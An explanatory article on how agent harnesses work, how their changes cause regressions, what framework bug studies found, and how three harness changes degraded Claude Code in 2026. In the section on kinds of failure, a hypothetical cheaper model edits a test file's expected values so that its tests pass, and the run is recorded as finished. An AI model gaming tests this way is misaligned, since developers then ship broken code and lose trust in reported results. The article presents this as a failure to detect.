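# Versioning, Testing and Regressions in Agent Harnesses

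## What is an agent harness, and what can go wrong when it changes?

An agent harness is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent, a program that can work through a task by acting on files, websites or other systems. A language model alone only takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a command, and it retains nothing between calls. The harness assembles the model's input, runs the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results to the model and ends the run. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are well-known harnesses for programming. Engineers also call a harness a scaffold.

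People use the word "harness" loosely, and de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four conditions. A harness must have a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, active management of what the model receives, and at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions. For example, code that ends the run at a dollar meets the last condition, but a prompt asking the model to spend no more than a dollar does not.

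All of this is ordinary code, and programmers change it often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports between 1.5 and 18 releases a week across five open-source harnesses. Any release can make an agent worse, more expensive to run or less confined, even though the model stays the same.

### One bug fix, turn by turn

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a library for building agents on the Claude Code loop, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The harness sends the model this request, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tool definitions, which give the name, purpose and arguments of each function the model may request. Everything the model receives in one call is its context.

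The model's first reply contains a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function is `Bash`, which runs shell commands, and the argument is `npm test`. The harness, not the model, runs the command and adds the output, three failing tests, to the history. On the second call, the context holds the original request, the first reply and the test output, and the model's reply contains `Read` calls for the source file and the test file. The third reply contains an `Edit` call for `auth.ts` and a call to rerun the tests, which now pass. The fourth reply reports the fix in plain text. Because it contains no tool call, the harness ends the run.

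Each model call, together with the execution of the tool calls it requests, is one turn, so this run took four. The ordered record of the model calls, tool calls, results, costs and reason for stopping is the run's trace. (Usage varies: Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, uses "turn" for the whole exchange between a user's message and the final answer.)

The harness has power because it controls what happens between a request for an action and its execution. In the formal description of an agent in *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model output may lead to several executed actions, or to none if the harness refuses the request.

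### The loop in code

An appendix to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) divides a harness loop into six phases: initialisation, building the context, calling the model, routing the reply to a tool or to final delivery, collecting the result, and checking whether the context has grown too long. The version below keeps this structure and adds limits on spending (in cents) and the number of turns.

```python
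def run(task, model, tools, allowed_tools, budget, max_turns):
    trace = [task]
    spent, turns, stop_reason = 0, 0, None
    while stop_reason is None:
        context = build_context(SYSTEM_PROMPT, tools, trace)
        reply = model(context)
        spent += reply.cost
        turns += 1
        trace.append(reply)
        for call in reply.tool_calls:
            if call.name in allowed_tools:
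                result = tools[call.name](call.args)
            else:
                result = "Refused: tool not allowed"
            trace.append(result)
        if not reply.tool_calls:   stop_reason = "finished"
        elif spent >= budget:      stop_reason = "budget"
        elif turns >= max_turns:   stop_reason = "max_turns"
    return trace, spent, turns, stop_reason
```

The set `allowed_tools` is an allowlist, so the harness runs the tools on it and refuses all others. The three lines before the `return` are the stop conditions, which end a run and record why it ended. The harness treats a reply without tool calls as the end of the run, but it could instead require the tests to pass first. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts deciding when to validate and when to stop among a harness's jobs.

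The budget limits what the run may use, but `spent` can exceed `budget` by up to the cost of one reply, because the harness receives that cost only when the reply arrives. Anthropic's SDK can exceed its budget in the same way, and its documentation advises users to leave headroom.

A small change in how a harness counts turns can change what a turn limit means. With `max_turns` at 2, the bug-fixing run ends before the edit. With `max_turns` at 3, the agent makes the edit and the tests pass, but the harness records `"max_turns"` with no closing message. On its current page, Anthropic tells users to allow one extra turn for the final text. In an older copy of the page, it described the option as counting "tool-use turns only", which would have made a limit of 3 enough. The difference in wording doesn't show whether the program changed or only its description.

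Two names in the loop have different meanings in that SDK. In the loop, `allowed_tools` is a strict allowlist, but in the SDK it lists tools that run without asking for approval, and unlisted tools remain available. The loop's `stop_reason` is the harness's own record, while the SDK's records why the model stopped generating text.

Nearly all the code after `reply = model(context)` handles values that came directly or indirectly from the model. This is model-dependent code, meaning harness code whose data or control flow depends on model output. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls it LLM-dependent harness code (LDH) and singles it out for testing because it must handle an enormous range of possible inputs.

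`build_context` looks simple but contains most of the engineering. The model retains nothing between turns, so the harness resends the whole history on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the harness sends 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens, over 50 turns to convey 100,000 tokens of distinct text.

Prompt caching reduces the computation needed for each model call. The model's provider reuses computation from an earlier call for the opening part of the context that is identical in both calls, so a harness puts fixed material first and appends whatever is new. Bolin explains that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically.

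Context compaction addresses a different limit, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one call. When the history approaches that limit, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. The summary can omit details, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose that after an update the agent no longer fixes the bug in `auth.ts`, or fixes it at twice the price. It is hard to tell the cause from the symptom. A traditional program often throws an exception where it fails, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and an early bad decision may not have visible consequences until many steps later. There are three quite different possible causes.

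The harness may have a specification bug, meaning that it no longer does what its developers intended. Change one line of the loop:

```python
        spent = reply.cost        # was: spent += reply.cost
```

Now `spent` holds only the price of the latest reply. With a budget of 50 cents, a limit of ten turns, and a model that keeps requesting tools at 20 cents a reply, the correct loop stops after the third turn, with 60 cents spent and `"budget"` as the reason. The faulty loop runs all ten turns, spends two dollars and reports 20 cents. Nobody would notice on a short task, because a run that finishes in two turns stays under the budget.

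Specification bugs can also raise an agent's cost without affecting its answers. When the Codex team first added support for MCP, a protocol for connecting outside tools, the harness did not list the tools in a consistent order. The model still received every tool definition, but the text no longer matched the previous call. According to Bolin, this caused cache misses.

A harmful change that works as written is harder to see. Suppose that the developers decide to save tokens by cutting long tool results:

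```python
            trace.append(result[:2000])   # was: trace.append(result)
```

The code does what they wanted. But if the test runner prints its summary of failures at the end, the model now receives only the first 2,000 characters of progress messages and none of the three errors. It may attempt a fix without the error messages or rerun the tests repeatedly. Another model might do better, for example by running the tests one at a time.

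The same harness change can hurt one model and help another. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) gave six models the same 24 small file tasks under prompts of increasing detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 23 tasks with a two-line prompt but only 14 with a prompt that had a four-step procedure and a list of permitted files. Qwen3.5:2B, a far smaller model, went from none to 14. All ten of Gemini's failures under the longer prompt were answers in the wrong format, and Cho suspects that the extra instructions led the model to explain its work in prose. The experiment was small, with one attempt per task, and it varied only the prompt, which included all the files. Still, changes of nine and fourteen tasks in opposite directions are hard to attribute to chance.

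Finally, there is plain model failure in a sound harness. Every line of the loop stays as it was, and the difference lies in the line that starts the run:

```python
run(task, cheaper_model, tools, allowed_tools, budget, max_turns)
```

The cheaper model requests an `Edit` to the test file instead of the source file and changes the expected values until the tests pass. `Edit` is on the allowlist, the run stays within budget, and the harness records `"finished"`. The loop has no bug to fix, though a developer could add a rule against editing tests as a new feature.

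The last two categories overlap. Zhang and colleagues ran four general-purpose harnesses with several models on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. If a harness works well with one model and badly with another, it may not be possible to say which part caused the failure. They also distinguish solving the task from ending properly, because a run can end normally with the bug still there, or solve the task and then end abnormally. This means `stop_reason` can't be used to tell whether a run succeeded.

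Someone deciding whether to install an update only needs to know whether the new harness does worse than the old one on the same tasks with the same model.

### What a test can catch

A regression is something that worked in an earlier version and works worse, or not at all, in a later one. The budget bug is a regression that a unit test can catch. A unit test runs a small piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with an exact expected output. Here the test replaces the live model with a scripted model, which returns replies chosen in advance. With the 20-cent replies described above, the correct loop must return 60, 3 and `"budget"`, and the faulty one returns 20, 10 and `"max_turns"`. The right answer is the same every time, and the check takes a fraction of a second. A unit test could also catch the tool-ordering bug by building the context twice from the same tools and comparing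 the two texts.

A unit test would not catch the problem with the truncated test output. A developer could check that the new line cuts a 5,000-character result to 2,000, and the test would pass because the code is correct. The harm comes from what the model does with the shorter text. Testing with a scripted model would not reveal it either, because a scripted model returns its prepared replies whatever the context contains.

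A behavioural regression is a worsening in success rate, cost or conduct that shows only when the harness runs with a model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, while keeping the model fixed. They report that every concrete case of degradation they documented had passed all of the project's existing automated checks.

A unit test that calls a live model should not require one exact output, because the model may word its final message differently each time, or read the files in another order, and still be correct. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, recommend checking for actions, such as whether the agent ran the tests before declaring success, and using looser checks on the outcome where several routes are valid. A single run is still weak evidence, because results can vary even when the harness has not changed.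 An agent that solves a task 75% of the time will pass three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

Besides exact outputs and success rates, a tester can check invariants, which are conditions that must hold at every step of every run, whatever the model outputs. The loop above has several: it never executes a tool outside `allowed_tools`, `turns` never exceeds `max_turns` (given a limit of at least one), and total cost stays below `budget` plus the price of the last reply. A tester can check these without predicting the model's behaviour, by feeding the loop thousands of random or hostile replies and looking for a violation. The tester has to calculate total cost by adding up the prices in the trace, because the faulty `spent` would show 20 cents.

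Invariants don't measure how well the agent performs, and a harness that refused every tool call would satisfy them all. The categories also occur together in practice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes both a routine that cleared the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once and a length limit in the prompt that worked as written but hurt coding quality.

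### The other kind of harness

Finding a behavioural regression means running the agent on many tasks and grading the results. The program that does this is also called a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation harness as the infrastructure that provides the tasks, records the steps, grades the outputs and adds up the scores. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects, uses the word in this sense. De Macedo distinguishes the agent harness, which acts during the task, from the evaluation harness, which judges it afterwards.

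The evaluation harness can also intervene during a run. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, lets testers set limits on time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. A run that hits one of these limits ends early and is still scored, nearly always as "incorrect". The agent harness may have limits of its own, in which case the run ends at whichever limit it reaches first. If a new release of the agent harness is slower, its score can drop because the evaluation harness cut it off, even though the agent would have solved the task with another minute.

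The grading can also be wrong. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one specific location. An agent that saved a correct script elsewhere would fail. A harness update that changed only the default folder could therefore raise or lower the score on such a task.

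## What kinds of bugs does harness code have?

Many developers build on an agent framework, a library that supplies the harness loop, the connections to model providers, the code for calling tools and the logging. A bug in the framework affects every harness that uses the faulty part. Maintainers of the popular frameworks handle bug reports and fixes in public on GitHub, so outsiders can study this code fairly easily.

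*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) classifies 409 fixed bugs from five frameworks. Of the five, LangChain runs steps in an order without loops, and LangGraph uses LangChain's components and adds workflows that can loop. CrewAI organises agents into teams with roles. AutoGen's agents work by exchanging messages, and a SmolAgents agent acts mainly by writing code that the framework runs.

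The researchers collected closed GitHub issues that had a bug label, the status "completed" and a link to a pull request (a proposed change to the code). By their cutoff date of 11 August 2025, this gave 820 candidates, 419 of them from LangChain. To keep LangChain from dominating the sample, they kept only 100 of its issues, chosen at random, which left 501 issues in total. They checked these by hand and removed duplicates, reports that mixed several bugs, and fixes that touched only tests or side tools. Of the final 409 bugs, 146 are from AutoGen, 88 from LangChain, 81 from SmolAgents, 77 from CrewAI and 17 from LangGraph.

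They counted only bugs in the frameworks. They left out application-level bugs, in which a developer's own program misuses a framework, and task-level failures, in which the agent fails although all the code runs as intended. Because of the LangChain sampling, the percentages below describe only this mix of frameworks. Their stated aim was a taxonomy, not an estimate of how common each kind of bug is.

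### Symptoms and causes

Each bug has one symptom, which is what the user observes, and one root cause, which is the fault in the code or its surroundings.

| Symptom | What the user observes | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or error | An exception with an error message | 222 | 54% |
| Initialisation failure | The framework won't install, import or start | 47 | 11% |
| Unexpected output | A wrong answer, decision, tool result or exported file | 41 | 10% |
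| Unexpected intermediate state | A wrong internal value, with no reported consequence | 29 | 7% |
| Unexpected execution sequence | Steps run in the wrong order, stop early or go missing | 20 | 5% |
| User configuration ignored | A setting has no effect, and no error appears | 14 | 3% |
| Incomplete or incorrect trace | The log omits or garbles part of the run | 12 | 3% |
| Performance anomaly | The framework is slow or hangs | 9 | 2% |
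| Other | For example, a broken link in the documentation | 15 | 4% |

About half of the bugs (52%) come from programming faults that could occur in any software, such as a forgotten case or a wrong variable. Another 22% have causes specific to agents. Documentation faults account for 12%, dependencies and the operating environment for 11%, and misuse by the user for 3%.

Of the 88 agent-specific bugs, 48 are model-related faults, where the framework sends a request that a particular model can't handle or fails to read the model's reply. In another 24, the framework gives the model wrong or stale information, or leaves out information it needs ("cognitive context mismanagement"). The remaining 16 are orchestration faults, where the framework coordinates steps or agents wrongly, for example by ending a workflow too soon.

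### Four bugs, from trigger to result

In LangChain's GitHub issue 32059, a user set `num_gpu=4` on `OllamaEmbeddings`, a component that turns text into lists of numbers for searching. It uses Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. LangChain accepted the setting but never applied it, and the whole computation ran on the CPU without any warning. A setting can get lost when code fails to pass an optional value to the function that needs it, which Zhang, Zhang and Tan call missing parameter forwarding. They found ten such faults and note that these rarely produce an error message. A limit on turns or spending could get lost the same way.

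A framework can also use a setting that the user didn't choose. In CrewAI-2647, a user turned on planning for a team of agents that ran on non-OpenAI models. CrewAI silently called OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to do the planning, and the user got an authentication error. The researchers class this as a documentation fault because the documentation didn't say that planning needed an OpenAI key. A user who already had a key would probably not have noticed the call to OpenAI.

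AutoGen-6531 affected only the log of a run. When AutoGen's client for OpenAI models made a call, it logged an `LLMCallEvent` that left out the list of tools available to the model. If an agent failed to run the tests, a developer reading the log couldn't tell whether the model had the test tool and didn't use it or never received it, and each problem needs a different fix.

SmolAgents-1097 is a case of context mismanagement. SmolAgents can have the model write a plan before it acts. The framework stored the plan in the history as an assistant message, the type used for the model's own text, then called the model again. Nothing in the context marked the end of planning, so some models kept planning instead of carrying out the task. The fix adds a user message after the plan that tells the model to carry it out. In another bug of this type, SmolAgents-606, the system prompt told a manager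 agent to delegate work through an argument called `request`, but the argument was actually named `task`, so the delegation failed.

AutoGen-6710 has an orchestration fault as its cause and an unexpected execution sequence as its symptom. It occurred in GraphFlow, the part of AutoGen where the developer defines a graph of agents whose arrows determine which agent acts next. Microsoft's *GraphFlow (Workflows)* recommends GraphFlow for strict control over the order of steps, including loops, but warns that it is experimental.

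A workflow with several loops triggered the bug. Suppose a writer agent receives an assignment and sends drafts to an editor and a fact-checker, which both return them for revision. Three arrows lead to the writer, but only the assignment can arrive before the writer has written anything. GraphFlow counted how many incoming arrows each agent was still waiting for, including those that loop back, as the contributor ZenWayne explained in *add activation group for workflow with multiple cycles* (2025). The writer's count would never reach zero, so the function that picks the next agent would find no agent ready, and the workflow would end with no draft.

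ZenWayne's fix groups the arrows so that GraphFlow counts the ones inside a loop separately from the ones outside it. It also adds tests for multiple loops and for an agent that loops back to itself. These tests can use a scripted model because the fault does not depend on what the agents write. A scripted model could not have shown that some models keep planning in SmolAgents-1097, although a test could have checked that an instruction follows the plan.

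### Where the bugs are, and where developers add tests

Zhang, Zhang and Tan divide a framework into five layers and assign each bug to the layer whose code the fix changed, with a separate row for documentation. They also check whether each fix came with a test.

| Layer | What it contains | Bugs | Share | Fixes with a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Connections to models, prompts, parsers for replies | 101 | 25% | 47% |
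| Orchestration | Workflows, agent teams, planning, conditions for ending | 82 | 20% | 66% |
| Action | Tools, code execution, delegation | 62 | 15% | 61% |
| Knowledge | Memory, retrieval, stored state | 56 | 14% | 45% |
| Infrastructure | Execution loop, messages between agents, monitoring | 54 | 13% | 31% |
| Documentation | Guides and examples | 54 | 13% | 0% |

The Intelligence layer is ordinary code that translates between the framework and the models, and every provider has its own rules. In AutoGen-6116, a developer sent several system messages to a Gemini model, which responded only to the last one. The fix merges them into one message before the call. LangChain-31511 was a bug in handling a model's reply. A model can send a tool call in pieces, and LangChain expected each piece to include the call's name and identifier. Qwen3 included them only in the first piece, so LangChain failed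 to join the rest to it.

Developers added a test to 47% of the fixes in the Intelligence layer, against 66% in Orchestration. With 101 and 82 fixes, chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about one time in a hundred. The paper suggests that developers may lack good tools for imitating external models in tests. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Infrastructure has an even lower rate, at 31%. Intelligence stands out because it has the most bugs and a below-average rate of new tests (the average is 51%, excluding documentation). The rate measures how often a fix came with a test, not how much of the layer's code the existing tests run.

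The 25% is a share of all bugs, not a rate per line of code, so a layer could lead simply because it is large. The lead also comes mostly from AutoGen, which has 42 of the layer's 101 bugs, and from LangChain and LangGraph, which have 38 counted together. Only 6 of CrewAI's 77 bugs are in this layer, while 23 are in Orchestration. In SmolAgents, Action has the most bugs.

### Do different frameworks have the same bugs?

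To compare two frameworks, the researchers took the share of bugs in each category and calculated a similarity score. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of shares and *m* is their average, the score is

1 − √JSD, where JSD = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. The scores range from 0.76 to 0.86 for symptoms, 0.80 to 0.88 for root causes and 0.62 to 0.81 for layers. The authors conclude that the frameworks have substantially similar bugs.

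For the layers, I think — or rather, the published counts suggest — that this conclusion is too generous.

Those counts reproduce the lowest similarity score, 0.62, for LangChain and LangGraph compared with SmolAgents, if the score is calculated with natural logarithms. In LangChain and LangGraph, 29% of the bugs are in the Knowledge layer and 7% are in the Action layer, compared with 4% and 30% in SmolAgents. With natural logarithms, even two frameworks with no category in common would score 0.17, so 0.62 indicates less similarity than it would on a scale that started at 0. The evidence for shared symptoms and root causes is stronger.

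Before trying to reproduce bugs from one framework in the others, the researchers looked at what triggers bugs, using the 273 reports that gave enough detail. Configuration was a factor in 251 of these, most often the choice of model or the definition of a tool. A particular operation, such as calling a tool or saving an agent to a file, was a factor in 101, and an unusual input in 56. Some bugs appear only when a workflow runs more than once. In AutoGen-6746, a workflow kept some state after the first query and the next query failed, so a test that ran the workflow once would have passed.

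They then chose 35 bugs and looked for each of them in recent versions of the other four frameworks. If they found an existing report with equivalent code, they counted a duplicate. Otherwise they adapted the code that triggered the bug to the other framework and ran it. If the bug appeared, they counted it as an adapted bug. If it didn't, they searched for a variant, a report with the same pattern of failure in a different component or setting. Sixteen of the 35 bugs (46%) turned up in at least one other framework, with 29 matches: 4 duplicates, 11 adapted bugs and 14 variants.

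A tester can therefore use another framework's bug list as a source of test cases. But the 46% probably overstates how often bugs transfer in general. For the bugs involving inputs and operations, the researchers favoured parts that all the frameworks have, such as messages and the saving of state. Nearly half of the matches are also variants, the loosest kind. The researchers reported the 11 adapted bugs to the frameworks' developers. One report led to a fix, community members confirmed six by reproducing or repairing them, and maintainers treated the other four as design limits or suggested an alternative. In one of those four, LangChain lost the details of tool calls when it saved a chat history, and the maintainers recommended moving to LangGraph's newer memory system.

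### Bugs in developers' own agents

A harness also contains the code that a developer writes on top of a framework. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) studied bugs in this code in *When Agents Fail: A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in LLM Agents*. (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark comparison has the same short title.) They read 4,341 posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums, and kept 1,268. On GitHub they excluded the frameworks' own repositories, so Zhang, Zhang and Tan would have left out most of these bugs. The sample still includes some library bugs, because developers ask for help with those too.

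Logic bugs, such as a missing step or a wrong condition, are the most common type on both main platforms, making up 22.6% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub. Bugs involving libraries and their versions (18.8% and 16.7%) and configuration bugs (18.1% and 16.7%) come next. Faulty control flow is the most common root cause on GitHub, at 34.4%, but causes only 14.4% of the bugs on Stack Overflow, where dependency conflicts and missing requirements are almost as common.

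Crashes make up 60.6% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 47.0% on GitHub, but the researchers could not determine the effect of 6.6% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 27.0% of the GitHub bugs. Among the bugs with a known effect, the share of crashes is almost the same, at 65% on Stack Overflow and 64% on GitHub. The lower overall figure for GitHub therefore doesn't show that finished projects crash less and fail more quietly.

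### What the samples miss

Crashes also dominate the 409 framework bugs, but they were rare in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026). The study collected 5,669 open and closed bug reports from January 2023 to March 2026, then sampled 250 each from AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain and LangGraph. All four frameworks are also in Zhang, Zhang and Tan's sample. Of the 1,000 sampled reports, only 5.5% described crashes, while 76% described incorrect functionality, mostly wrong or missing results.

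The gap is partly due to different definitions. Zhang, Zhang and Tan count any exception as a crash or error, but Zhu and colleagues count a crash only if the program fails to start, stops unexpectedly or loses its core function. Selection probably matters too. A crash comes with an error message that points to the faulty code, which may make it easier to fix, and a sample of fixed bugs would then contain too many crashes. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects, and the 54% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of harness bugs that cause crashes.

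Finished harnesses have a somewhat different mix of bugs. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classifies 3,864 bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all closed by 12 December 2025. API and integration problems caused 21% of them, and configuration problems caused 16%. The reports also include faults in the agent loop: 163 cases of exceeding memory or context limits, 38 of compaction removing critical information, 29 of infinite loops or recursion, and 18 of lost conversation history. The researchers inferred the causes from the reports and the discussions below them, so these labels are less certain than labels based on the code of a fix.

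These findings don't show how many of the bugs were regressions. Zhang, Zhang and Tan recorded symptoms, causes, components and triggers, but not whether the same function had worked in an earlier release. The closest figure comes from Zhu and colleagues, who classified 12% of their sampled reports as API incompatibility, in which a change to a framework's interface breaks existing agents.

The framework data are also old for this kind of software, since they end in August 2025. The transfer test shows that some of the same faults exist in later versions, including LangChain 1.2.7, but the share of each kind of bug may have changed.

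The most serious gap concerns behavioural regressions. The sample of 409 includes only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and got fixed, and Zhang, Zhang and Tan acknowledge that silent and unreported failures are missing. Their definitions would also exclude the change that cut test output to 2,000 characters, treating it as a task-level failure because the code did what its developers intended. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues likewise count a model's wrong output as a bug only if the tool produces it consistently. That rule is sensible for sorting individual reports, but it works badly for gradual harm. If an update lowers an agent's success rate from 75% to 70%, no user sees the drop, because each additional failure looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

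## How did three harness changes degrade Claude Code in spring 2026?

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026. Users said it had become less intelligent, and later forgetful and repetitive, and some used up their usage allowance unusually fast. On 23 April, Anthropic reported that three separate changes to the harness had caused the decline, and that the API, through which programs call its models, had worked normally. The changes also affected the Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product.

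| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | A faster, cheaper return to an old session | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

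This account comes from Anthropic, which doesn't name the evaluations or give the number of sessions each change affected. Outsiders can't check that the API was sound, but they can make a few comparisons using Anthropic's release notes and some users' logs.

### Less reasoning by default

Claude models can write out reasoning before they answer or request a tool, and the effort setting controls how much. More reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code used high effort by default. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen.

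In Anthropic's evaluations, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. On 4 March the company made medium the default and explained the decision in a dialog inside the program. Users could switch back, and after complaints Anthropic added a startup notice and a visible effort selector, but most users kept the default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

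Anthropic's internal evaluations had shown a loss from the change to the effort setting, but Anthropic wrongly judged that users would accept it in return for speed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore mistaken in claiming that the evaluations caught none of the three problems.

Anthropic may have made the repair in stages. Its *Changelog* entry for 7 April records a return to high effort for Team and Enterprise customers, API key users, and people using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The entry doesn't mention individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. Anthropic says that by 23 April the default was high for all users, except on Opus 4.7, where it was one step higher.

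### The optimisation that kept deleting

The harness resends the conversation history on each turn. This history normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. Resending it takes little compute while the API has the conversation cached, but the cache expires after a period of inactivity. The API must then process the whole conversation again when the user sends the next message. InfoQ reports an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user who returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens could spend a significant part of their allowance on one message.

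Anthropic shipped two responses to this problem on 26 March. One, listed in the release notes, was a prompt that encourages users to clear the conversation when they return after 75 minutes or more. The other was not listed. After an idle hour, the harness would have the API drop all reasoning except the most recent block. The cache was already gone by then, so changing the old text would not cause an extra miss. The harness was supposed to drop the old reasoning only once.

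Instead, it repeated the instruction with every later request until the program closed. A flag that nothing resets would behave in this way, as in this sketch (which is not Anthropic's code):

```python
if minutes_idle > 60:
    clear_old_reasoning = True    # no line sets it back to False
```

Suppose a user and the agent are working on the failing tests in `auth.ts`. Before lunch, the model writes two reasoning blocks. In block A, it works out that the file compares a time in seconds with one in milliseconds. In block B, it decides to leave the shared clock function alone because the billing code relies on it. The user returns after more than an hour and sends a short message before each of the next four model calls. Without these messages, Anthropic's API could count several model calls as one turn. The model writes block C on the first turn, D on the second and E on the third.

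| Turn after the pause | Reasoning it should have received | Reasoning it received | Where the cached text stops matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | The cache has expired |
| 2 | B, C | C | Where B stood |
| 3 | B, C, D | D | Where C stood |
| 4 | B, C, D, E | E | Where D stood |

The second column assumes that A stays out once the harness drops it. Anthropic writes that it meant to resume sending the full reasoning history, which could also mean that A would return.

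The model still receives every message, tool call and tool result on all four turns. From turn 2, it can see that it left the clock function alone but not why, so it might now change the function and break the billing code. Users noticed repetition and odd tool choices, which fits an agent that can see its past actions without the reasons for them.

The change was intended to make one request cheaper, but it caused cache misses that made later requests more expensive. The last column of the table shows why the misses occurred. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that after any change to the cached text, the API has to recompute everything that follows. Suppose block C led to a `Read` call that returned 10,000 tokens. The API processes those tokens on turn 2, when they are new, and again on turn 3, because C has disappeared from the text before them.

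Anthropic believes these misses explain the complaints about usage limits, but it gives no figure for the extra cost. Other faults were causing misses at the same time, so the complaints may have had several causes. The release notes for 1 April list two of these faults, including tool definitions that changed mid-session, and the notes for 8 April list a third.

### How the bug got past the checks

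The faulty change passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole program) and everyday use by Anthropic's staff.

One reason is that the bug appeared only after an hour's pause. A test would have had to simulate the pause and then check the second request after it, because the first was correct. Such a test is easy to write with a scripted model and an adjustable clock, once somebody has thought of the case. It skips 61 minutes, sends two messages, and checks that only the first request includes an instruction for the API to clear anything.

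Anthropic calls sessions left idle for an hour or longer a corner case. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had 11 of them open when he read the explanation, and he estimated that he spent more time in them than in recent sessions.

The stored conversation would also have misled a developer who inspected it, because nothing would have been missing. According to *Context editing*, a page of Anthropic's API documentation, the API removes the reasoning on its own servers while the harness keeps the full history. The API's reply includes the number of turns of reasoning it cleared, so an automatic check on that number could have exposed the repeated clearing.

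Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One, run only inside the company, changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning. It happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed the bug even when they tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. If the display change also reached ordinary users, many may have avoided the bug, but the company doesn't say how many.

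Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to the other relevant code repositories, but missed it with Opus 4.6. This is modest evidence that better review would have helped. The test covered a single bug that the company already knew about, and there is no count of false alarms. Opus 4.7 was also not released until 16 April, six days after the repair.

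### Two length limits in the system prompt

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. To counter this, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

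That result is hard to assess because Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks and runs it used, or whether 3% means three percentage points, a difference that can take thousands of runs to distinguish from chance. If a company runs enough evaluations, one will probably show a drop by chance. Two models showed similar results, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing one line does little harm if the result was a false alarm. Anthropic blames the line only in combination with other prompt changes.

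InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after the repair. The phrases the user quotes differ from the line with the word limits, so they don't show that Anthropic failed to remove it. The user also said that a workaround improved the results, but gave no measurements. Still, ordinary users had little official information about the changes. The release notes for 16 April omit the length limits, and those for 10 April omit the repair of the clearing bug. These omissions are one reason to record prompts and defaults with every version.

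### One coding error and two wrong trade-offs

Only the repeated clearing was a coding error. The harness did something its developers had not intended, and a test could have checked whether it handled each request correctly.

The lower effort setting and the length limits worked as designed. In both cases, Anthropic knowingly risked some quality for another benefit and misjudged how much harm the change would do. More testing would probably have prevented the length limits, because a broader evaluation eventually showed the harm. It would have helped less with the effort setting, because Anthropic had already measured a loss in quality and had to guess how much users would mind.

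Even without the bug, the clearing also involved a trade-off, because a single deletion already leaves the model with less of its own reasoning. Anthropic says it wanted to shorten waits and lower costs for users. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic mainly wanted to cut its own costs and used waiting times as an excuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links changes of this kind to an industry-wide shortage of computing capacity. These motives are compatible, since a request with fewer tokens is faster and cheaper for everyone.

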